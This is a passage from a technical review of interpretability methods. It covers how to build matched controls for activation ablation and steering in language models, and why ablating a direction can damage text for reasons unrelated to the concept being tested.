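Additive steering doesn't have this problem, because adding any vector of a given length moves every state the same distance. A "norm-matched" control that is adequate for steering may therefore be very weak for ablation.

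Making the random direction exactly orthogonal to the target, by subtracting its component along u and rescaling, doesn't help much. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two is already typically only 0.016, and ablating the orthogonal version removes just as little from the hidden state.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* partly defends its random control by showing that it had an effect. Removing a random direction at all 80 layers changed 42 of 50 completions in the first half of the test and 44 of 50 in the second, while the number of derailed responses went only from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second. These counts don't show that the random ablation disturbed the model as much as the target ablation did. A single changed token alters the context for everything after it, so even a very small disturbance can change most completions somewhere.

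### Matching the size of the removal

A matched control is an edit along another direction that disturbs the model by the same amount, according to some stated measure. For ablation, the obvious measure is how much the edit removes from the hidden states.

One could raise the ablation strength on the random direction until the state moves as far as it does under the target ablation. In the example, this takes an s of about 13 and moves the projection from 1.6 to about −18, far outside its natural range (the values it takes on ordinary inputs). The target ablation only moves the projection on the target direction from 20 to 0. Another option is to remove many random directions at once, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. Removing 4% of the squared length would take about 164 of them, and removing many small components may affect the later layers differently from removing one large one.

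Control directions are usually better if the states already have large projections along them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. In models trained on both images and text, they ablated the direction that separates the two kinds of input while the models answered text-only questions. Removing it at one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about following a route but raised it by 5.6 points on questions of formal logic, whereas general damage to the model would probably have lowered both.

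They then tested whether the effect was specific to this direction or came from the amount removed. Over a block of eight layers, they compared it with other directions whose ablation removed equal "energy", meaning squared projection. They measured the drop on the spatial task minus the drop on the logic task. This difference was 15.2 points for the target direction and −1.9 ± 3.6 for the matched directions, so the amount removed does not explain the effect. They also ran the same ablation on the language model LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture but no image training. It lowered LLaMA-7B's score on the route questions by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 for Chameleon.

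What a control should match depends on the value that replaces the projection onto the target. Suppose this projection averages 20 and varies around that by about 3. Setting it to zero moves a typical state by about 20, while setting it to its average (affine ablation) moves the state by only about 3. A control should therefore match the squared projection for zero ablation and the variance for affine ablation.

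When an ablation removes learned features that are active only on some tokens, the control should also account for when those features are active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features associated with self-correction. Its controls were three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Removing the target features lowered the model's self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing the controls raised it to 4.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both kinds of ablation had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt, which is evidence that the control was strong enough.

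### Directions refitted on shuffled labels

The estimation procedure might also produce disruptive directions whatever the labels. To test this, researchers keep the texts and the method but scramble the labels. With matched pairs, they flip a coin for each pair to decide which text counts as having the property, then recompute the difference in means. Unlike a random direction, the resulting direction comes from the same data and lies among those in which the states vary.

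A control direction may also be very similar to the direction being tested. Luo and colleagues built 320 shuffled directions for a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Their cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.577, and 25.3% were above 0.5. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

The reason is simple once one separates the part of each pair's difference that lies along u. Suppose every pair differs by a vector of length 10, with 6 units along u and 8 units in some unrelated direction that varies from pair to pair. With true labels, the 6s add up and the 8s tend to cancel. With n random signs, both mostly cancel, and what remains is about 6√n along u and 8√n elsewhere. Rescaling to length one makes the √n disappear, so the typical cosine with u is about 0.6 in size, positive or negative,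 however many pairs the researcher collects. The general formula that Luo and colleagues derive is

spread of the cosine ≈ rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and rms is the root of the average square. It predicts 0.606 for their data, close to the measured 0.577.

In steering experiments, the positive and negative copies of the target in the shuffled directions cancel on average. In ablation they don't, because ablation ignores a direction's sign. If the relevant signal lies only along the target direction u, ablating a direction at cosine c to u removes a fraction c² of that signal. For cosines with a spread of 0.577, this fraction averages a third, so part of the harm done by the control would come from removing the target. The comparison would then understate how much more the target matters than the control directions. It is therefore worth making the controls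 orthogonal to the target by subtracting the target component from every shuffled direction and rescaling the result, then checking how much ablating each one removes.

### Matching the change in the output

Edits that move the state equally far can still have very different effects on the next-token probabilities. The standard measure of that effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

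where p is a token's probability before the edit, q its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. If two tokens go from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75, the KL divergence is about 0.14. If nothing changes, it is 0.

For a small push of size c along v, Luo and colleagues use the approximation KL ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv), where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, a push half as large along the first changes the probabilities by about the same amount. Matching on size ignores this difference, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the size of the push along each direction until it produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. The prompts have to be unrelated to the behaviour, or the intended effect would count as part of the disturbance.

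Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, discard candidate directions whose KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds a threshold. This screens out very disruptive edits, but the limit applies only to the target edit, so it doesn't show what an equally disruptive edit along another direction would do.

Raj ran size-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls side by side. The experiment covered seven behaviours, among them sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj fixed each steering setting on one set of questions and tested it on another, which left 109 distinct settings. The outcome was the shift in probability, in the intended direction, between two given answers. The mean gain was 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. For every setting Raj then drew 20 directions of each control type. Pooling the results for the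 four models gives:

| Control | Mean gain of the control | Settings where the real direction beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same size | 0.001 | 96% |
| Refitted on shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The means are strong evidence that the learned directions matter. The last column is less uniform, and in Llama 3.1 the real direction beat the shuffled ones at only 53% of settings. The overlap that Luo and colleagues found is a likely reason, since Raj shuffled the labels in the same way. KL matching also sometimes failed. In Mistral, 18% of attempts missed the target value by more than the 10% tolerance.

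Control directions can have a mean effect near zero even if each one changes the output, because a random push raises the probability of the intended answer about as often as it lowers it. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the real vector shifted the answer score by 4.23. At equal KL divergence, the 95th percentile of the shift was 2.35 for random directions and 3.84 for directions drawn from the eight main components of the states' variation. The real vector's shift exceeded both, but by much less than it exceeded zero.

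A test of text quality is unlikely to show this cancellation, because most large disturbances make text worse, whatever their sign. A matched control in an ablation experiment may well cause a clear drop in quality too. The relevant numbers are the difference between the target's drop and the controls' drop, and the spread among the controls.

Raj's results also depend on the form of the output. When the model gave free-form answers instead of choosing between two options, sycophancy still rose and fell with the steering, but hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale whichever way Raj steered. The specificity controls covered only the two-choice questions.

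### When the control changes the output too

Srivastav's study of output language shows how much the conclusion can depend on the outcome measured. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, while a random push of the same size made only 2.7% Chinese. For the reverse change, which started from 89.0% Chinese, the language direction reduced the share to 0.1% and the random push reduced it to 86.6%.

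In some other models, especially the larger Qwen models, random pushes also moved the output noticeably towards English, though the language direction was always more effective. These models seem to tend towards English when disturbed, so a shift towards English is weaker evidence for a language direction than a shift towards Chinese. Srivastav concludes that one should judge specificity against a model's background sensitivity instead of expecting random edits to do nothing.

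The same caution applies to Srivastav's ablation. Setting the language projection to its average at layer 24, the final layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this one direction to represent language. The random controls were matched in size to the steering pushes, not to the ablation, so they don't show how much of the fallback an equally large removal along another direction would cause.

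Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, acknowledges having no such control. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and removed their directions one at a time from OLMo-2 7B. Removing a direction affected continuations about its own kind of content more than continuations about the other five. Over 48 prompts, the gap widened from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, and the gap rose from 0.08 at the smallest strength to 3.59 at the largest.

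Comparing moral text with the other five kinds of content partly controls for general damage, because uniform damage would leave no gap between them. But disturbing any stable direction might affect some kinds of text more than others, and the study had no random or otherwise matched direction to compare with. Reblitz-Richardson therefore calls the results "preliminary, uncontrolled", and notes that the largest effects came from strengths far outside ordinary conditions. To calibrate the geometry of the moral directions in a smaller model, Reblitz-Richardson had built six non-moral directions, for properties such as sentiment, tense and topic, using the same number of pairs and the same kind of probe. Ablating their counterparts in the 7B model, after checking that they remove a similar amount, would test whether moral text suffers more from losing a moral direction than from losing any well-estimated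 one.

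## What have ablation experiments found about text and behaviour?

In three experiments from 2026, removing a direction or a set of features from a network changed the targeted property far more than random removals did. The targeted properties were how story-like a text is, a chat model's habit of asking questions instead of answering, and a small network's record of its own recent surprises. Researchers often call a direction "load-bearing" when the output depends on it, but they also need to specify which property of the output depends on it, on which inputs and under which edit. None of the three experiments shows that a network needs the removed part to produce good output in general.

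### Features that go with storytelling

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. They defined it as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (how far the text centres on characters who act and experience things), event sequencing (how clearly one event follows another) and world building (how easily a reader can imagine the setting).

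They did not look for a single narrative direction. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each dⱼ is a learned direction, or feature, and zⱼ is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. Liu and colleagues ran their models on 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, which other language models had rated for narrativity. They kept every feature whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small open models. They then removed the whole set S at the output of every layer, at every token except the special one that opens each text:

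h' = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the features in S

Removing a feature differs from directional ablation, which also removes what other features contribute along the same direction. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a state is 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5, 4). Removing the first feature subtracts 2d₁ and leaves (3, 4). Directional ablation along d₁ leaves (0, 4), because it also removes the 3 units that the second feature contributes along d₁. Removing a feature is often the narrower edit, and it does nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. But Liu and colleagues removed more than a thousand features at once in each model, so their result is about the whole set rather than any one direction.

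For comparison, they removed ten random feature sets of the same size, drawn from all layers. The models then answered 900 prompts on 90 topics, half asking for a story and half for an explanation. Two larger language models rated the outputs. On passages with human ratings, the scores from these two models correlated with the human ones at 0.83 or higher.

| Rating | Change after removing narrative features | Change after removing random features |
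|---|---|---|
| Gemma, agency | −1.86 | −0.36 |
| Gemma, event sequencing | −1.40 | −0.44 |
| Gemma, world building | −1.27 | −0.36 |
| Llama, agency | −1.53 | −0.06 |
| Llama, event sequencing | −1.20 | −0.11 |
| Llama, world building | −1.03 | −0.05 |

These are large drops. Gemma's average agency score across stories and explanations fell by 1.86, from about 3.0 to about 1.1, almost the bottom of the scale. However, nonsense or a one-line reply would score about as low, and the edit sometimes made Llama give short replies, such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance."

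To check whether such outputs explained the drop, Liu and colleagues discarded every prompt for which any version of the output was highly repetitive or had 20 words or fewer. This left only 160 of the 900 prompts for Gemma and 166 for Llama. On these prompts, agency still dropped by 2.00 in Gemma, compared with 0.28 for random removal, and by 1.38 in Llama, where random removal had no effect. Repetition and brevity therefore don't explain the result, although the filter would miss text that is long and varied but makes no sense.

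Three of the authors also compared 90 pairs of Llama stories, one from each kind of ablation, without knowing which was which. They judged how narrative the stories were rather than how good, and by majority vote picked the one written under random ablation in 78 pairs. If the edits had been equivalent, the expected number would have been 45, give or take about 5. The comparison included broken outputs, which avoids hiding damage but means some stories may have lost because they were broken.

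Some of the text written after the edits was fluent but wasn't a story. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, unedited Llama described a rider who swerved, hit a pothole and fell. With only the features most closely tied to agency removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. The edit seems much more likely to have removed a specific property of the writing than to have made the writing worse overall.

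The multiple-choice tests support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they first appear to. Removing the narrative features lowered Gemma's accuracy at picking the right ending for a short English story by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for random features. On elementary science questions, its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.1 for random features. Part of this contrast may come from the format, because the story test scores the probability of a whole sentence and the science test scores a single letter. The narrative features had a smaller advantage over random ones on a third test, which uses personal blog stories and also scores letters. Removing them lowered Gemma's accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 3.4 for random features, and Llama's by 2.0, compared with 0.4.

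The main weakness is the control, because Liu and colleagues matched the random sets in number but not in layer or in how much they contribute to the hidden state. Ablating random SAE features, like ablating random directions, usually removes little. In Gemma, roughly 100 of about 16,000 features per layer are active at a given token, so a random set of 2,529 would have only about 15 active at that token across all 26 layers. Features whose activation rises with narrativity over whole passages are probably active much more often. Some of the gap between the two ablations could therefore come from how much each one removed. Random features that are active as often and as strongly as the narrativity features would have been a better control.

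It is also unclear how much the selected features relate to narrative. Many of their automatically generated descriptions mention grammar, and one Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity is described as "punctuation and sentence endings". When Liu and colleagues compared passages only with others from the same genre, the selected features' median correlation with narrativity fell below 0.3 in every model. The features therefore partly distinguish genres, and removing those that track sentence endings might harm any kind of prose.

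Liu and colleagues then grouped the features by the rating they correlated with most strongly and removed each group separately. In Llama, the groups were similar in size, but removing each one had a very different effect on stories.

| Features removed from Llama | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| 414 event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
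| 381 world features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features lowered the event rating more than removing the event features did. The world features carry information that is readable but not especially important to the output. Their activity correlated at 0.88 with the world-building ratings of Llama's own texts, but removing them lowered those ratings by less than half a point.

Together, the selected features clearly affect how story-like these two models' writing is. It is still unclear whether they affect it more than other equally active features do.

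### Questions instead of answers

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali tested a narrower behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger chat model. The inputs were 100 short requests about socially delicate situations, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." The model gave a substantive answer to 58 and derailed on 42, usually by asking for clarification. A panel of six language models labelled the replies using a written definition, under which off-task replies also counted as derailed.

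The direction was the difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups of requests, measured at layer 40 on the last token before the answer. Jalal-Kamali estimated it from half of the requests and removed it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no request was tested with a direction estimated from it.

| Test half | Derailed, no edit | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
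|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 requests | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second 50 requests | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The model answered every request under all three conditions, which also makes it possible to count how many individual labels changed. In the first half, 14 requests stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. If the edit had been equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split as uneven as 18 to 0 would occur about once in 130,000 trials.

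The random ablation reworded most answers, but it is a weak control because it removes so little from the state. The outcome measure somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking damage for an effect, because the panel's definition would count a broken or irrelevant answer as derailed. General damage should therefore have raised the derailment rate, but the rate fell by more than half.

The lower rate does not show that the answers improved, because Jalal-Kamali did not report a separate quality score for the ablated answers. A clarifying question may also be a sensible reply to a request that gives so little information about the friend. The direction itself may be misnamed. A probe trained on the hidden states of a different model, which had 1 billion parameters and had not written these responses, predicted the larger model's derailments with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.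 A probe trained on the larger model's own states reached 0.87. Some of the signal therefore comes from the prompts, and the direction may partly track how ambiguous a request is. If so, removing it would make the model treat an ambiguous request as a clear one.

Fourteen responses derailed after the ablation. Twelve were among the 44 that had derailed before it, and two were new. Several explanations are possible, and the counts alone aren't enough to choose between them.

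The estimate of the direction is imperfect, since the two halves of the data gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both are equally noisy estimates of one true direction, with independent errors, each has a cosine similarity of about √0.82, or 0.91, with that direction. Ablating such an estimate removes about 82% of the projection onto the true direction and leaves 18%, which might be enough to cause some derailments.

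The same information may also lie along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number, and so can the rest of the network. Jiang tested this in small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking brackets. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a new probe at the same layer nearly always recovered the original accuracy.

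This exact failure is less likely at layer 40 of Llama, because once the difference in means is removed, linear probes cannot learn the distinction from the data used to estimate it. But the model may represent the same distinction along different directions at other layers, and Jalal-Kamali removed the layer-40 direction at every layer. Training new probes on the ablated states at each layer would help test this explanation.

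Alternatively, some derailments may have a different cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an average change after an intervention does not show that the edited part is necessary, or that no other part could do the same job. The experiment supports the claim that this direction contributes to most derailments on these requests, but not that the model cannot derail without it.

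### Confusion in a world model

A direction can also matter for an internal signal and have no detectable effect on the quality of the output. The clearest of the three cases comes from a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen in an environment, and not from a language model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, a system that learns to act by practising inside such a model. At each time step t, the world model updates a list of numbers called its recurrent state:

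hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where zₜ₋₁ summarises the previous observation and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. From hₜ the model predicts the next summary before it receives the observation. The recurrent state resembles a hidden state, except that it passes from one time step to the next and not up a stack of layers.

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small version, with 256 numbers in hₜ, on simulated control tasks, mainly swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. Aadithiyan measured surprise as the KL divergence between what the model predicted and what it inferred after seeing the observation. A probe trained on hₜ to recognise steps with above-median surprise gave a score that depended largely on earlier steps. A running count of surprising steps, in which each step's weight shrinks by 5% per time step, accounted for 80% of the variation in the score, compared with 52% for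 surprise at the current step alone. Aadithiyan calls this accumulated signal "confusion".

Removing the probe's confusion direction from 600 held-out states lowered the confusion score by 0.586 on average. Removing each of fifty random directions instead changed the score by an average of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and none had an effect close to 0.586.

This immediate result is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect. A linear probe computes w·h + b, so removing the component of h along w makes the score equal b for every state, whether or not the network uses that direction. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/16 with w, so removing it hardly affects the score. Almost any network with a working probe would produce this pattern.

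The later time steps are more informative. After the edit, the network continued updating as usual, and 81% of the effect remained after one step, 60% after five and 50% after ten. If the network had recomputed its confusion from each new observation, the effect would have vanished at once. The edited component therefore influences later states. The effect fell faster than expected at the first step, but by step 10 it had shrunk to 62% of its step-1 size, close to the 63% expected from a loss of 5% per step.

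Aadithiyan also tested a rule that decides whether to check a real observation or keep relying on the model's own predictions. Removing the confusion direction reversed 81.7% of these decisions, compared with an average of 24.7% for random directions. However, the rule compares the same probe's score with a threshold, so the reversals are not independent evidence about behaviour. Across five separately trained models, the effect on the score exceeded the range for random directions in all five, and the effect on the decisions did so in three.

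Prediction error is a more independent outcome and the closest measure here to output quality. Removing the confusion direction did not change next-step prediction error clearly more than removing a random direction did in any of the five models. The network carries forward information about recent difficulty, but its short-term predictions don't detectably depend on this direction. The test could have missed a small effect, and the same information might also survive along other directions.

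### For what, on which inputs, under which edit

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formula that makes these conditions explicit. The result of an intervention experiment is an average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn from a stated population of inputs, I is an edit drawn from a stated population of edits, and Y is the score that the researcher records. Changing the score or either population changes the quantity that the experiment estimates.

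| Experiment | Inputs, X | Edit, I | Score that changed, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Requests for stories and explanations | A set of features, at every layer | Narrativity of the text |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | Delicate everyday requests | One direction, at every layer | Share of responses that derail |
| Aadithiyan | States from a simulated control task | One direction, in the recurrent state | Confusion score |

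The ranking of features by ablation effect can reverse depending on whether the effect is measured on a probe's score or on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They split the direction of a truth probe into SAE features. Removing features that had a large weight in the probe but were not among those that most affected the model's answer shifted the probe's score by a relative 0.24 and changed 6% of answers. Removing features that ranked high on both probe weight and effect on the answer shifted the probe's score by 0.05 but changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing random features changed 1% of answers.

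Part of that contrast is built in, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the second group for its influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The features also affected which answer the model gave, but it would not be fair to say that the model's honesty depended on them. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from true to false, and accuracy did not rise.

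Removing a part of the model can also harm performance on one task only because it harms performance on nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. With one selection method, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a direction could likewise harm performance on a task even if the direction isn't specific to that task.

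In the narrative experiment, Liu and colleagues selected features using English texts and then tested story completion in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. In Gemma, removing these features lowered accuracy significantly more than random removal in all four languages. In Llama it did so only in English, where accuracy fell by 7.1 points, compared with 0.7 for random removal. In Russian, the drops were 1.6 and 0.9 points. The evidence that Llama needs these features to complete stories is therefore limited to English.

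The result can depend just as much on where the edit is made and how many directions it removes. Srivastav sharply reduced Chinese output by removing the language direction at the final layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, but removing it in the early or middle layers did not have this effect. Jiang found a similar contrast within single layers, between removing one direction and removing many. On two tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and composing permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one probe direction was removed. Jiang then used INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, with a limit of 100. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with at most 3.9% when the same number of random directions was removed. From the single-direction test alone, a researcher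 could easily have concluded that the networks did not use the information.

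## Why can removing a direction damage text even if the model does not use the concept?

Ablating a direction deletes the differences between texts along that direction and gives every hidden state a new projection onto it, usually zero. Only harm from the deletion is evidence that the output depends on the information those differences carried. The new projection can damage the text by itself if the later layers rarely received such values in training. Even when the damage does come from lost information, that information may concern a property other than the one the direction is named after. In both cases, the damage overstates how much the output depends on the concept.

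### Separating lost information from a bad replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts a value that makes the model treat the text as if it were a different text, or that conflicts with the rest of the hidden state in a way that never occurred in training.

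Comparing edits that delete the same information can separate the harm of losing that information from the harm of the value that replaces it. Affine ablation gives every text the same projection onto the direction, and the information lost is the same whichever constant is used. Harm here means how far the model's predictions move, on average, from its original ones. If a constant of 0 gives a harm of 0.9 and another constant gives 0.1, missing information can explain at most 0.1 of the harm, and the other 0.8 comes from the choice of zero.

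Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

No edit whose replacement value is independent of the text can do less expected harm than replacing the value with a*. This includes edits that use random values, such as projections copied from unrelated texts, because their expected harm is an average of g(a) over the possible values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the average value and improve it by gradient descent.

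They tested this on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences in which one person, such as Mary, hands something to another, such as John, and the model should name the recipient. They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing the output with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. So for a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the harm from zero ablation did not come from missing information. Their argument also covers directions, but they measured these percentages on heads and MLPs, and the figures could be quite different for a direction in the residual stream.

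Even the smallest harm is only an upper limit on the effect of deletion, because every available value may cause small errors in the later layers. But optimal ablation can hide a real dependence if the researcher fits the constant, a*, to the wrong texts. Suppose a model uses a direction to track whether it is writing a story, and the researcher fits a* on stories alone. The best constant will be a value typical of stories, so the model will go on writing stories and the ablation will look harmless. Fitting a* on a mixture of stories and other texts avoids this, because no single constant suits both.

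### Directions that overlap the common mode

Zero is an especially bad replacement value when the direction points partly along the common mode, the large component that nearly all states at a layer share. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied the states leaving the final layer of several chat models. In the three models they checked, the average direction for ordinary prompts had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all states. The states therefore cluster far from zero, mostly on one side of it.

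A difference in means cancels the common mode only if both classes have exactly the same amount of it on average. Suppose the first number in a state is the common mode and the second is how story-like the text is. Stories average (97, 5) and manuals average (95, 0). The common mode differs by only about 2%, but the difference in means is (2, 5), which gives u ≈ (0.37, 0.93). This direction has a cosine of 0.37 with the common mode.

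The average manual then has a projection of about 35 and the average story one of about 41. Full ablation removes the whole projection, although only the difference of 5.4 distinguishes stories from manuals. The rest is the same for every text, so it can't be information about any of them. Both averages end up at roughly (82, −33). The second coordinate ordinarily lies between 0 and 5, so this is far from the states of either kind of text. Replacing the projection with its overall average removes the same information but puts both averages at (96, 2.5), halfway between the two classes.

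Marshall and colleagues point out that even when full ablation removes everything a linear probe could read, the new state may not be meaningful.

Dang and Ngo's experiments with emotional stories show how this affects text that has little to do with the named property. They estimated directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid from 120 stories per emotion, none of which named its emotion. Each direction separated one emotion's stories from those of the other three. They then calculated how often full ablation at the final layer would change the model's top choice for the next token. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

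| Direction removed | Cosine with the common mode | Top token changed in that emotion's stories | Top token changed in the other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 0.04 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Sad | 0.05 | 9.4% | 7.3% |
| Happy | 0.18 | 23.4% | 14.7% |
| Angry | 0.35 | 19.6% | 24.9% |

Removing the "angry" direction changed more tokens in stories about other emotions than in the angry ones. The other stories did not depend on anger, so a change in the text does not by itself show that a story depends on the removed emotion. In each of the eight models tested, the direction with the largest overlap caused the most changes in the other emotions' stories.

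### What ablation does at the last layer

For an edit made after the final layer, one can work out the effect on the output exactly, because no later layer reacts to it. Most current models rescale the final hidden state to a standard size and then multiply it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher its probability. In Dang and Ngo's derivation, the scores are

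ℓ(h) = √d · W G h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries in the state, G is a fixed matrix that rescales each entry, and W has one row for each token. Now ablate u with strength s. If κ is the cosine between h and u, then h·u = κ‖h‖, and the edited state is

h' = h − sκ‖h‖u

Putting h' into the first formula and taking out the factor ‖h‖/‖h'‖ gives

ℓ(h') = (‖h‖ / ‖h'‖) · [ℓ(h) − s√d κ f],  where f = W G u

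The factor in front multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which token scores highest. It does make the probabilities somewhat more or less concentrated, which affects the output if the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the top one.

The rest of the effect is the term s√d κ f. The list f contains one number per vocabulary token and is the same for every text. For a "happy" direction, f might be large for "joyful" and "delighted". Only κ, the cosine between the state and the direction, varies with the text. Ablating a direction at this point therefore amounts to adding a fixed bias to the vocabulary, scaled by κ.

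This also explains why overlap with the common mode causes trouble. Let c be a unit vector along the common mode, let λ be the cosine between h and c, and let r be the part of h at right angles to c. Then

κ = λ(u·c) + (u·r)/‖h‖

For ordinary text, λ is close to 1 and the second term averages to zero. So if u has a cosine of 0.35 with the common mode, κ is around 0.35 in size even on text unrelated to the concept. Reducing s makes the bias smaller on all texts alike, so it can't remove the bias from unrelated text alone.

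The effect of ablation also depends on the sign of κ. Ablation moves the projection to zero, which lowers the scores of the concept's tokens if κ is positive but raises them if κ is negative, so removing a direction can make those tokens more likely.

The formula holds only for edits made after the last layer. An edit in the middle of the model passes through later attention and MLP layers, which can amplify or cancel it. But if the direction overlaps with the common mode, the edit still shifts nearly every state the same way.

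### Why the same tokens keep winning

A model's own scores change at every step because different words fit at different points in the text. The bias from ablation stays almost the same if κ does. In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, the bias lowers the scores of "dragon" and "slept" and raises the score of "and". The small bias changes each score by 1 and the large one by 3.

| Token | Step 1, no edit | Step 2, no edit | Step 1, small bias | Step 2, small bias | Step 1, large bias | Step 2, large bias |
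|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dragon | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| slept | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| and | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With no edit or a small bias, the model writes "dragon" and then "slept". With the large bias, it writes "and" both times, and keeps writing it until another token's unbiased score exceeds that of "and" by more than the bias. This is how text collapses into repetition even though the model's scores before the bias is added still favor the right words.

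Dang and Ngo compare the size of the bias with that of the scores using an index,

β = s√d |κ| σ(f) / σ(ℓ)

where σ is the standard deviation across the vocabulary. When β is far below 1, the bias only rearranges tokens that were already close in score. When it is around 1 or more, the bias largely decides the ranking. A researcher can calculate β before generating any text, which makes it a cheap warning sign for edits at the last layer.

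In the story experiments, Dang and Ngo removed the happy, sad and afraid directions from three models at s = 3, three times the strength of full ablation. The frequency of emotion words rose by 470% on average because Gemma-2-9B had started repeating them in a loop. In the worst combination of model and emotion, 55% of the stories collapsed. Judged by word count alone, the stories would have seemed far more emotional after the ablation.

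Automatic judges can also be misleading on collapsed text. Dang and Ngo ran two widely used harmfulness classifiers on 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B. One labeled 1.7% of them harmful and the other 98.3%. On 120 fluent outputs from the same experiment, the two classifiers agreed. A judge of some other property, such as how sad a story is, could fail in the same way, and its ratings would depend more on how it handles nonsense than on what the ablation removed. It is safer to report the number of collapsed outputs alongside the judge's ratings for only the fluent ones.

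### Damage through the first token

Replacing the projection with its average avoids the shift along the common mode, but can still do a lot of damage. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used this kind of ablation to study how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how far this shifted the second.

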